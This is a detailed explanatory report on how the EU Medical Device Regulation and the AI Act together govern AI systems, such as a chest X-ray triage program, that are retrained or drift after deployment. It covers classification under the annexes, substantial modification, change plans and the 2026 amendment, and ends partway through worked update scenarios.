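# When sector regulation and general AI law both govern an AI system that changes after deployment

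## What changes in an AI system after deployment, and who regulates it

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems change after they go on sale. For example, a company might win approval for a program that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones, such as those showing a suspected collapsed lung, to the top of the radiologist's list. A year after selling it to hospitals, the company retrains the program on newer images and releases the new version. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act both apply to that update. Under each law, the company must determine whether the retrained program is still the product that passed the original check or a different one that needs its own check. The two laws use different tests, so the company may reach a different answer under each.

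### Two laws and the people they bind

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is sector law, which covers one kind of product or business, while the AI Act is horizontal law, which applies to AI systems across sectors. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops the X-ray program, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the hospital that uses the program. The MDR calls the provider the manufacturer. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements. For all but the lowest-risk medical devices, this assessment involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated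 to assess products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment left these definitions unchanged.

The same amendment moved the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices to August 2028, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues note in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026). A company retraining its X-ray program today therefore answers to the MDR and is only preparing for the AI Act's test. How the two kinds of law fit together also depends on the sector: medical devices fall under both, vehicles are mostly outside the AI Act, and banks answer to their own supervisor under both.

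### Three sources of changed behaviour

The X-ray program can begin to perform differently even if nobody changes it, because the data it receives can change. The hospital may buy another scanner, technicians may alter the settings, or the mix of patients may shift. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists such changes, along with the choice of image reconstruction software and changes in how a disease presents. The program would still give the same output for the same image, but it now gets more images wrong. Drift is the general word for a change over time in a deployed system's accuracy or behaviour, whether the model or its environment changed, though statisticians divide it further. Moving a program to a new hospital can reduce its accuracy immediately. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites a widely used program for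 predicting sepsis, sold by the records company Epic, which did much worse in a new hospital than its first reports had suggested.

A provider can change a deployed system by updating it. For example, the maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without surgery, retrained it under a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted when it first authorised the device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one and do no worse in subgroups of patients. An update can also come from further up the supply chain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a worked case in which the vendor of a hiring tool replaces the underlying general-purpose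 model with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy shifts markedly. In another case, the customer's personnel department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor supplied. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same.

Last, a model can learn in use, adjusting its parameters from the cases it handles, without anyone deciding to release a new version. If ten hospitals bought the same X-ray program, each would be using a different model after some months. The AI Act's definition of AI includes such systems, because it covers machines that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

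Authorised medical devices hardly ever learn in use, although most public argument about adaptive AI is about systems that do. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that AI devices on the market are generally "locked", with their parameters fixed at authorisation, and that the United States had authorised over 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that most radiology tools cleared by the FDA are also locked. Radiology accounted for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices authorised there up to the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. China forbids learning in use outright for devices in practice, as *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers in the EU often sell a static model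 because a new conformity assessment for each change is expensive. One of them works for the device maker Philips, which has an interest in the point, though the American figures suggest that makers there also tend to sell static models.

Those figures come mainly from Wu and colleagues, who reviewed FDA approval documents for 416 AI devices up to July 2023. They found that 101 devices had been updated at least once, typically 17 months after the previous approval. Only six of these were reported as having been retrained on new data, and only three of the six gave any indication of how much. The most common type of update, in 55 devices, added a new task. For example, one program that detected wrist fractures was extended to ankles and elbows. The study counts only updates for which the maker obtained a new approval, so it misses small changes that didn't need one. The figures are also three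 years old. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted devices with a plan, agreed with the FDA in advance, that lets the maker change the product later without a new submission. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 43 of 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4%. A company that meant to retrain often would have good reason to ask for such a plan, so the low share also suggests that retraining is uncommon, though it doesn't measure retraining directly.

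In medicine, an AI model usually stays fixed while the conditions around it change. The provider occasionally issues an update, but it is more likely to add a feature than to refresh the model. It is less clear how much harm the fixed models are doing. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, many of these products were only a few years old in 2024 and had not yet shown a critical decline in performance.

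### Why product law assumes a fixed product

An authority can't examine every unit of a product that a company sells, but it can examine one version thoroughly, or have a notified body do so, and let the company sell any number of matching copies. The test evidence then applies to all of them. This works well for a hip implant, because the thousandth one is the same as the one tested in the laboratory. Changes are difficult to handle under this approach because the evidence may no longer apply once the product differs from the certified version.

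Under US law, a medical device is evaluated at one point in time and expected to stay largely unchanged in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Later changes generally require a new submission. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach, adopted from older EU product rules. *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, says that a high-risk system "should be considered to be a new AI system" when it changes in a way that may affect its compliance or when its intended purpose changes. The recital makes an exception for systems that keep learning, provided the provider determined the changes beforehand and the first assessment covered them. By contrast, *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in the MDR for approving or monitoring algorithms that teach themselves after deployment.

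Ordinary software had already strained the assumption. According to *2022 Blue Guide*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the Commission's 2022 guide to EU product rules treats software updates as something like maintenance unless they substantially modify the product. Retraining is hard to place in either category because it may leave every feature and screen unchanged, as maintenance does, but its purpose is to change the system's answers.

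This has two consequences for AI. First, everything afterwards is judged against the initial assessment, so a provider gains by describing its product and expected changes broadly at the start. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because it decides who will bear the cost of later checks. Second, and more seriously, a rule triggered by someone changing the product does not apply when the product stays the same but the conditions around it change, which is the most common way for a medical AI system to go wrong.

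### The update problem

When a regulator has found a medical AI system safe and effective, it must decide whether to authorise only the version it examined or let the company sell a system that learns and adapts. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, a short article in *Science* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019), called this the "update problem", which is now its usual name. The question seldom comes up for drugs and ordinary devices, but it is hard to avoid with AI because the capacity to improve with new data is much of the reason for wanting the technology.

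Freezing a model keeps it the same as the version that was tested, even as the patients change, while letting it adapt keeps it current but means that nobody has examined the version now in use. Wu and colleagues measured both risks in models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They trained models on images from one American hospital and tested them on images from two others. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland scored about 0.84 on images from there and 0.645 on images from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 Boston images raised its Boston score to 0.883 but lowered its Maryland score to 0.691.

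The other pairings of hospitals showed the same pattern. On average, retraining raised performance by 0.075 at the new site and lowered it by 0.176 at the old one. A careful company would probably cause a smaller loss, since the experiment retrained only on images from the new hospital, and mixing in some from the old one should help. Still, neither version worked well at both hospitals. A regulator would have failed patients in Boston by barring changes to the original version, or patients in Maryland by approving the retrained one. Approving a separate version for each hospital might have served both, but the FDA's main approval route did not allow retraining for a single site.

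Babic and colleagues argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive systems misses the main risks, which come from how predictive models work. The data change, the relation between the data and the disease changes, and some models are unstable. Locked systems face these risks as well as adaptive ones. Babic and colleagues therefore held that regulators should focus on whether a system is reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike. To check this, regulators should put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into plans, written before sale, for how the algorithm may change.

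American law has since gone furthest with the plans. Congress authorised them in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. On monitoring, the agency was still asking the public a month later how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to the Congressional Research Service. Given how few devices have a plan and how many encounter new data, the article's order of priorities looks right. But monitoring, unlike the plans, catches a bad version only after it has been used on patients.

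### Duplication, conflict and gap

Putting a horizontal law on top of a sector law can go wrong in three ways.

Duplication means that both regimes require the same thing of the same company. A single retraining of the X-ray program may count as both a "significant change" under the MDR and a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. A substantial modification is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Freyer and colleagues point out that the two regimes can share one conformity assessment, but the company must still meet both sets of requirements. Doing so takes money and time, and it makes patients safer only if the second set catches something that the first missed.

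In a conflict, obeying one law delays or breaches the other. Suppose the company's monitoring shows that the program has begun to miss collapsed lungs in elderly patients and needs retraining. Under the AI Act, post-market monitoring means collecting evidence on a product in use to identify any need to "immediately apply" a correction. If the company planned for the retraining in the first assessment, the Act does not treat it as a substantial modification, and the company can release the retrained version at once. The MDR does not yet have such a mechanism, though the Commission proposed one in December 2025. If the retraining counts as a significant change under the MDR, it has to wait for a new assessment, and the old version keeps missing collapsed lungs in the meantime. The mismatch is partly conceptual because, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes, the AI Act's idea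 of substantial modification has no direct counterpart in the MDR.

A gap is a risk that neither regime requires anyone to address. Some gaps arise when a model stays the same but the conditions around it change. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* finds no rule on when radiology software should be updated or who should notice that a model has become unreliable. Afdideh and colleagues explain that in the United States a slow decline in accuracy is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot show it.

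Other gaps arise between products. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's program uses that score to set ward alarms, with tight limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest to spare nurses false alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its program on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm program was validated on the old scores and may now perform worse. The update to the first program has changed the second program's input data. The AI Act's rules on monitoring and on cooperation between suppliers are partly relevant. But the alarm program itself has not changed, so a test triggered by a change to the product would not require anyone to recheck it under either law.

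## How the EU AI Act decides which law applies

The AI Act classifies a system by its purpose and by the product it belongs to. Classification does not depend on whether the system learns in use or how often its provider retrains it. The provider first checks whether the system is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and whether that product needs an assessment by an outside body. If both are true, the provider then checks whether the product law is in Section A or Section B of the annex. Otherwise, the provider checks Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nicknamed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules to their current form in July 2026.

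| Result | Example | What applies | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Section A | X-ray triage software | The AI Act and sector law, checked in one assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | Automatic emergency braking in a car | Sector law, and almost none of the AI Act | Depends on the sector law |
| Annex III | CV-sorting software | The AI Act, alongside any other law on that use | 2 December 2027 |
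| None of these | A simple medical device that its maker certifies itself | Sector law, plus any general AI Act rules such as those on transparency | No high-risk duties |

### Safety components and outside assessment

The X-ray program from the previous section is high-risk under Article 6(1) because the software is itself a medical device and the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives examples of AI built into hardware, such as a program that controls the dose from an infusion pump. The simplest medical devices fall outside the high-risk class because their makers can certify them without an outside assessment.

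The term "safety component" is harder to apply. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. The 2026 amendment kept both tests but narrowed the first, so that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. According to Recital 7 of the amendment, the provider determines that purpose, and an AI system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

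So the provider's description of its product decides the first test but not the second. Suppose an infusion pump contains an AI program that saves battery power. Article 6(1a) appears to exclude the program because its purpose is efficiency. But if a fault in it could switch off the pump during treatment, Article 6(1b) makes it a safety component. The provider therefore has to work out what would happen if the program failed, however modest its purpose. Article 6(1b) omits the definition's reference to property, so a convenience feature that could damage only property may not count as a safety component.

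Article 6(1c) covers products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. An AI feature in one of these products is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves instead of using a notified body if they follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that EU law accepts as evidence of compliance. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat the AI system as high-risk whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses. Article 43(3) now makes clear that a high-risk classification doesn't by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body.

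However, a manufacturer can assess its own product only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, according to a timeline that the European Parliament's research service compiled partly from European Commission data. That standard concerns quality management, a separate duty under Article 17, so the published standards do not yet make self-assessment possible.

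An update can also change a system's classification. For example, a lift company might use AI to send lifts to the floors where most people are waiting. Because this is performance optimisation, the system is probably not a safety component. If an update lets the program decide how the doors react to an obstruction, a failure could injure someone, and the system becomes high-risk. Retraining the program to predict waiting times better would not normally change its classification. Updates that add a new task, the most common kind in the study by Wu and colleagues, are the most likely to require a provider to classify its system again.

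### What each branch leads to

Section A now lists eleven laws that cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to these products, in addition to each sector's own rules.

The nine laws in Section B cover cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment, parts of aviation and, since July 2026, machinery. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in these products from nearly all of the Act. The classification rule in Article 6(1) still applies, as do a new Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or contain final provisions. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision, apply only once the sector law incorporates the AI Act's requirements.

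Article 109 is an example of how the Act affects Section B products indirectly. It amends the EU regulation on vehicle safety so that the Commission must take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Carmakers have nothing new to comply with until those rules exist. The amendment refers only to Articles 8 to 15, which don't cover reassessment after a substantial modification, post-market monitoring or incident reporting, so a carmaker's duties in these areas come from vehicle law.

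Annex III covers uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The hiring tool whose vendor swapped the underlying model falls under employment. Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and can't use the exception if the system profiles people. Products under Annex I have no such exception. Outside biometrics, providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance without a notified body.

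Banking law is in neither section of Annex I, so a bank's credit-scoring model comes under the AI Act through Annex III. Separate clauses coordinate the Act's duties with those under financial law.

Some systems fall under both annexes. Osborne Clarke notes that, under the draft guidelines, the biometrics part of Annex III covers systems that infer a patient's health from gait, heart or brain signals. Some of these will also be medical devices. Article 43(3) now requires the provider of such a system to follow the conformity assessment procedure in the device law.

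### One assessment under two laws

The provider of a Section A product must satisfy both the AI Act and sector law, but Article 8(2) lets it include the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation in the files and procedures that sector law already requires. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) allow the same for risk management and quality management. The provider then signs one declaration of conformity, and one CE marking covers both laws.

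The assessment follows the sector's procedure. The notified body that examines the X-ray program under the MDR also checks it against Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and assesses the company's quality management under Article 17, so the company doesn't need a second certificate from another body. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two sets of paperwork. It must also ask the standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with both laws.

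All this depends on notified bodies having the authority and skill to examine AI. A body needs a designation under the AI Act to do this, but as an interim measure, Article 43(3) lets bodies that already assess Section A products examine AI systems too, provided the authority that approved them has checked certain conditions, including their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

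The amendment is unclear about what happens after that date. Recital 18 describes an interim power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end in late January 2028. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. The duties for Annex I products start in August 2028, so if the power ended in January, it would expire six months before any medical device needed an AI Act assessment, and a body still waiting for its designation could not carry one out. The article is the binding text and is easier to read as letting a body that applied on time continue, but it doesn't expressly provide for that.

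A notified body's designation will also depend on the types of AI it can assess. A new Annex XIV lists codes for these types, separate from the codes for product laws. One AI code is for image and video processing, and another is for "AI systems that learn from their environment", presumably including programs that keep learning in use. A body competent to assess a fixed X-ray program may therefore lack the designation for a version that learns.

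### When the duties start

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively because the standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. For a system in both annexes, the amendment specifies which procedure to follow but not which date applies. On a literal reading, the Annex III duties would start eight months before the Annex I duties, although the provider is supposed to use a single sector procedure.

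The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 43, 72 and 73, on conformity assessment, post-market monitoring and incident reports, are outside those sections and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are postponed, so in practice these articles do not yet apply to any system.

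Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". Under Recital 39, what counts is the date of the first unit. If the X-ray company sells one copy before August 2028, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without an AI Act assessment. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

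The exemption gives a company a reason not to retrain a model, even when the model needs it. The Act does not define a significant change in design, and it is debatable whether new parameters in an otherwise identical program are one. If they are, a company that retrains must meet the Act in full. A company that leaves its model alone stays outside these rules, including the duty to monitor, even as the hospital's scanners and patients change. The MDR still applies, so patients keep some protection. The company could avoid the uncertainty by retraining just before the deadline, but this helps only until the model next needs retraining.

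### What Article 2(13) can remove

The rules on shared paperwork leave every duty in place, but the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the application of particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for high-risk systems under Annex I. It can do so where a Section A law gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, provided the limitation does not lower the overall level of protection under the AI Act. The Commission must specify the systems, requirements and conditions by 2 August 2027.

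Articles 9 to 15 contain most of the technical requirements, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Articles 17 to 25 cover quality management, record-keeping, corrective action and the responsibilities of companies along the supply chain. For medical devices, risk management and quality management are obvious requirements to leave to device law, because makers already do both under the MDR. The requirement to look for bias in training data is harder to leave to device law, because the Commission would have to find an equally protective rule there.

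It is hard to predict how much the Commission will cut. If the AI Act complemented sector law entirely "without duplicating" it, as Recital 37 describes, Article 2(13) would have almost nothing to remove. The article's existence suggests that legislators at least partly accepted the complaint about duplication, but they left the Commission to find the duplicates.

The list omits the three provisions that matter most for a changing system, so the Commission cannot use Article 2(13) to stop them from applying. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, and Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents. A company that retrains its X-ray program will still have to apply both the AI Act's test for modifications and the MDR's, and its monitoring and reporting must satisfy both laws.

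Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is on the list. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, that system must include procedures for handling modifications, running the monitoring that Article 72 requires and reporting incidents under Article 73. The Commission could reduce paperwork by accepting the device maker's existing quality system in place of these procedures, but the duties to monitor and report would remain. This may not save much paperwork, because Article 17(3) already lets a company put the AI Act's procedures into its existing quality system.

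The Commission could, however, affect Article 43(4) indirectly, because a change can become a substantial modification by affecting compliance with the technical requirements. If the Commission decided that the MDR protects patients well enough on accuracy and limited Article 15 for medical devices, a retraining that affected only accuracy might no longer affect compliance with the AI Act, and so might not require a new assessment under it. Limiting the documentation rules in Article 11 could have the opposite effect. Providers of learning systems declare their planned changes in the technical documentation, and a planned change that wasn't declared there would lose its exemption from reassessment. A carelessly worded limitation could therefore change how updates are treated without mentioning them.

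The Commission must make these limitations by delegated act, a type of rule that supplements a law and that either the Parliament or the Council can block. The Council's press text on the amendment refers instead to "implementing acts", which go through a committee of member states and which the Parliament cannot veto. This appears to be a mistake, since both an earlier draft from the Council of the EU (2026) and the version in the Official Journal use "delegated acts".

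After the Commission adopts an act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might not take effect until February 2028, six months before the duties for medical devices begin. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft. Until it does, a device maker has to prepare for the full set of requirements.

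### Machinery moves to Section B

For machinery, the amendment instead deleted the old directive from Section A and added its replacement, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, to Section B. An industrial robot with an AI safety component is still high-risk under Article 6(1), but its manufacturer no longer has to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. Recital 42 attributes the change to the possible overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector.

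In exchange, the Commission must add further AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (logs), 72 (post-market monitoring) and 73 (incident reports). This is a much stronger instruction than the one for vehicles, where the Commission only has to take the technical requirements into account. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

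For a robot that changes after sale, the result should be one set of monitoring and reporting duties in one law, whereas the maker of a medical device has two sets. Article 43(4) is missing from this list too, but with the opposite effect. A device maker must apply both the AI Act's test for reassessment and the MDR's, while for machinery only the Machinery Regulation's rules on modified machines apply. The list also omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. Unless another law imposes similar duties, a factory that uses an AI-controlled robot will not have the monitoring duties that the AI Act gives a hospital using the X-ray program.

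The machinery arrangement is also more exposed to delay. If the Commission is late with its acts under Article 2(13), device makers face the full AI Act. If it is late with the machinery rules, machinery remains excluded from the AI Act, and manufacturers have to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing AI requirements, which cover control systems whose behaviour evolves by itself. A machine with such a system must keep to its set task and movement space, record its safety-related decisions and remain open to correction. Recital 42 sets the August 2028 deadline partly to avoid a legal gap, so legislators evidently did not regard these requirements as a full substitute for the AI Act's. Delay is a realistic prospect, since the Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026 and it was still collecting comments on a draft in July.

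Medical devices may yet be treated like machinery. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act only a limited role, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an update from the law firm Taylor Wessing. The July amendment did not adopt that change, so for now a device maker that updates its product must deal with both laws.

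## Medical devices in the EU: two legal tests for one update

Before the X-ray company releases a retrained version of its program, it must check whether the change could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions for using it, under the MDR, and whether it is a substantial modification, under the AI Act. Many updates meet both tests, but some meet only one, because the AI Act also covers matters such as bias and record-keeping and is the only one of the two laws with an express exception for planned changes.

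### Changes under the MDR

Annex IX of the MDR, the usual assessment procedure for software, has two rules on change. Section 2.4 requires a manufacturer to tell its notified body about any plan to substantially change its quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) or the range of devices that system covers. Section 4.10 requires the manufacturer to get the notified body's approval before making a change to an approved device that could affect its safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

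The threshold in Section 4.10 is low. A change meets it if it "could" affect performance, and most retraining is meant to do that. But the consequence can be mild, because a supplement covers only the change.

Section 4.10 may not apply to the X-ray program at all. The section refers to a certificate that a notified body issues after examining one device's technical file, and the MDR requires that certificate mainly for the highest-risk devices and for implants. Diagnostic software usually belongs to the middle risk classes, IIa and IIb, where the notified body certifies the quality system and examines the files of a sample of devices. If the X-ray program is in one of these classes, the company's duty to report a change comes mostly from Section 2.4 and from its contract with the notified body. Annex VII of the MDR requires that contract to cover changes to a device's approved design and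 intended use.

The phrase "significant change", which companies often use for a change that needs approval, comes from the MDR's transition rules. CERRE recommends the official guidance on those rules as a model for the AI Act, because it has a flowchart and examples of software changes that count as significant and ones that don't. According to its title, however, the guidance covers only devices still certified under the directives that preceded the MDR. A manufacturer can use its examples when discussing an update with a notified body, but they aren't an interpretation of Annex IX.

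### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, or modifies the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the provider sells no more copies and only existing customers use the modified system. The July 2026 amendment changed neither provision.

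The word "affected" has two possible readings. On a strict reading, a change affects compliance whenever it alters something the requirements cover, so retraining that makes the program more accurate counts. On a looser reading, a change counts only if the system might no longer comply. Recital 128, which refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, fits the strict reading slightly better. CERRE prefers a looser one and suggests that official guidance should ask whether a change "significantly" affects performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. It warns that too broad a test would discourage companies from improving their products.

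The history of the term "substantial modification" also supports the looser reading. The AI Act took the concept from the EU's older product rules, and the Commission's guide to those rules treats a modification as substantial only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. An update that only made a product safer would not qualify. But the legislators did not copy that condition into Article 3(23), so a company that relies on it is taking a legal risk.

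The second part of Article 43(4) contains the exception for planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation under Annex IV, point 2(f). The description must cover the planned changes to the system and its performance, and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

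Most medical AI does not obviously fit that wording. The X-ray program learns only when the company retrains it. The company can rely on the definition in Article 3(23), because a retraining that it planned in the first assessment is not an unforeseen change. CERRE similarly concludes that the vendor's recalibration of the hospital risk score under a declared plan is "likely" to fall outside the definition. Article 3(23) doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be, so a careful company would write the full description under point 2(f) anyway.

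CERRE explains that, under the Commission's product guide, a company undergoing a new conformity assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. Both the MDR and Annex VII of the AI Act let a notified body approve some changes with a supplement. But Article 43(3) of the AI Act does not apply that part of Annex VII to medical devices, which follow the MDR's procedure. It is therefore unclear whether a supplement under the MDR would count as the new assessment that Article 43(4) requires.

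The July 2026 amendment extended the quality management part of Annex VII to medical devices. Under that part, a provider must inform its notified body of any intended change to the approved quality system, whereas the MDR requires this only for substantial changes. A company changes its quality system when it rewrites its approved retraining procedure, but not when it retrains its program under that procedure.

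### What the joint guidance settles

The main official guidance on using the two laws together is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of member-state representatives (MDCG, 2025). The AI Board, the equivalent committee under the AI Act, also endorsed it. The guidance is not binding and is not an official position of the Commission.

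MDCG confirms that one assessment covers both laws and adds that the MDR's sampling rules still apply. Before issuing a certificate, the notified body must examine at least one representative device for each category in class IIa and at least one for each generic group in class IIb. If the X-ray company sells several similar programs, the notified body might certify the company after examining the file for a program other than the one being updated. The first assessment is the baseline for judging every later change, but for some devices nobody outside the company may have looked closely at that assessment.

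MDCG gives no firm answer on whether the two tests for changes will match. It calls substantial modification "an autonomous concept" under the AI Act and leaves the details to guidelines that the Commission has to write. Someone will then have to assess how those guidelines apply to medical devices, it adds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers only classification. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on substantial modification, and MDCG does not appear to have revised its answers. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary by a company that sells compliance templates, still listed the June 2025 text as current in August 2026. The summary advises manufacturers to put every change to the model, data, architecture or intended purpose through both tests separately.

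MDCG goes further on planned changes, saying that a change that qualifies for the AI Act's exception "should not be understood as a change to the certified medical device" under Section 4.10 of the MDR's Annex IX. The AI Act's exception would then also apply under the MDR, so a planned correction would no longer have to wait for MDR approval.

The legal basis for this is weak. The AI Act's exception does not amend the MDR, and Section 4.10 has no exception of its own. The best argument for MDCG's view is that when a notified body approves a device together with a plan for changing it, it also approves the planned changes. This argument holds only if the notified body examined the plan as thoroughly as it would have examined the finished update. MDCG therefore expects the manufacturer to specify the changes clearly, state the performance it expects at the start and explain how it will validate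 later versions.

Even if notified bodies accept the argument, it may not help the X-ray company much. MDCG mentions Section 4.10 but not Section 2.4, which matters more for devices in the middle classes. It discusses only systems that continue to learn, not fixed models that a company retrains from time to time. The exception also depends on an assessment under the AI Act, which medical devices do not need until August 2028. Until then, a company that wants to update its product under a plan has to persuade its notified body under the MDR alone. MDCG expects later EU guidance to build on the change plans being developed by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The United States already uses plans of this kind.

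### Four updates to the X-ray program

Suppose that it is 2029 and the program has passed a joint assessment for use in adults. The technical documentation includes a retraining plan under which the company may add newer training images from the same types of scanner and the same mix of patients. Each new version must catch at least 90% of actual collapsed lungs overall (its sensitivity) and at least 85% in every listed patient group. The figures here and below are invented.

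| Update | Approval under the MDR? | New assessment under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining within the documented limits | Judgement: no, if the notified body accepts MDCG's view | No |
| New alert threshold for a new scanner | Probably yes | Judgement: depends on the plan and on whether accuracy changes |
| Use in children | Yes | Yes |
| Change in training data that affects bias but not clinical accuracy | Judgement: no, if accuracy holds in every patient group | Probably yes |

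**Retraining within the limits.** The company adds 20,000 recent images to the training data, and sensitivity rises from 91% to 93%, with no group below 88%. The plan covers this update, so it meets neither test if the notified body agrees with MDCG. If sensitivity rose to 93% overall but fell to 82% in patients over 80, the plan would not cover the update, and the company would have to apply both tests.

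A plan can also let a product change a great deal in small steps. If the plan limits only how much each version may differ from the last, ten updates that each lower sensitivity by half a percentage point will lower it by five points in total. A fixed minimum, such as the 90% here, limits the total decline. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could also require periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though CERRE acknowledges the extra burden.

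The program gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and raises an alert above 0.60. Collapsed lungs score lower on images from a new scanner, so the company lowers the threshold to 0.52 for that scanner. The program detects more collapsed lungs but also raises more false alarms, which push other urgent patients down the radiologist's list. The lower threshold could affect performance under the MDR. If the instructions list the supported scanners, adding one also changes the conditions for use.

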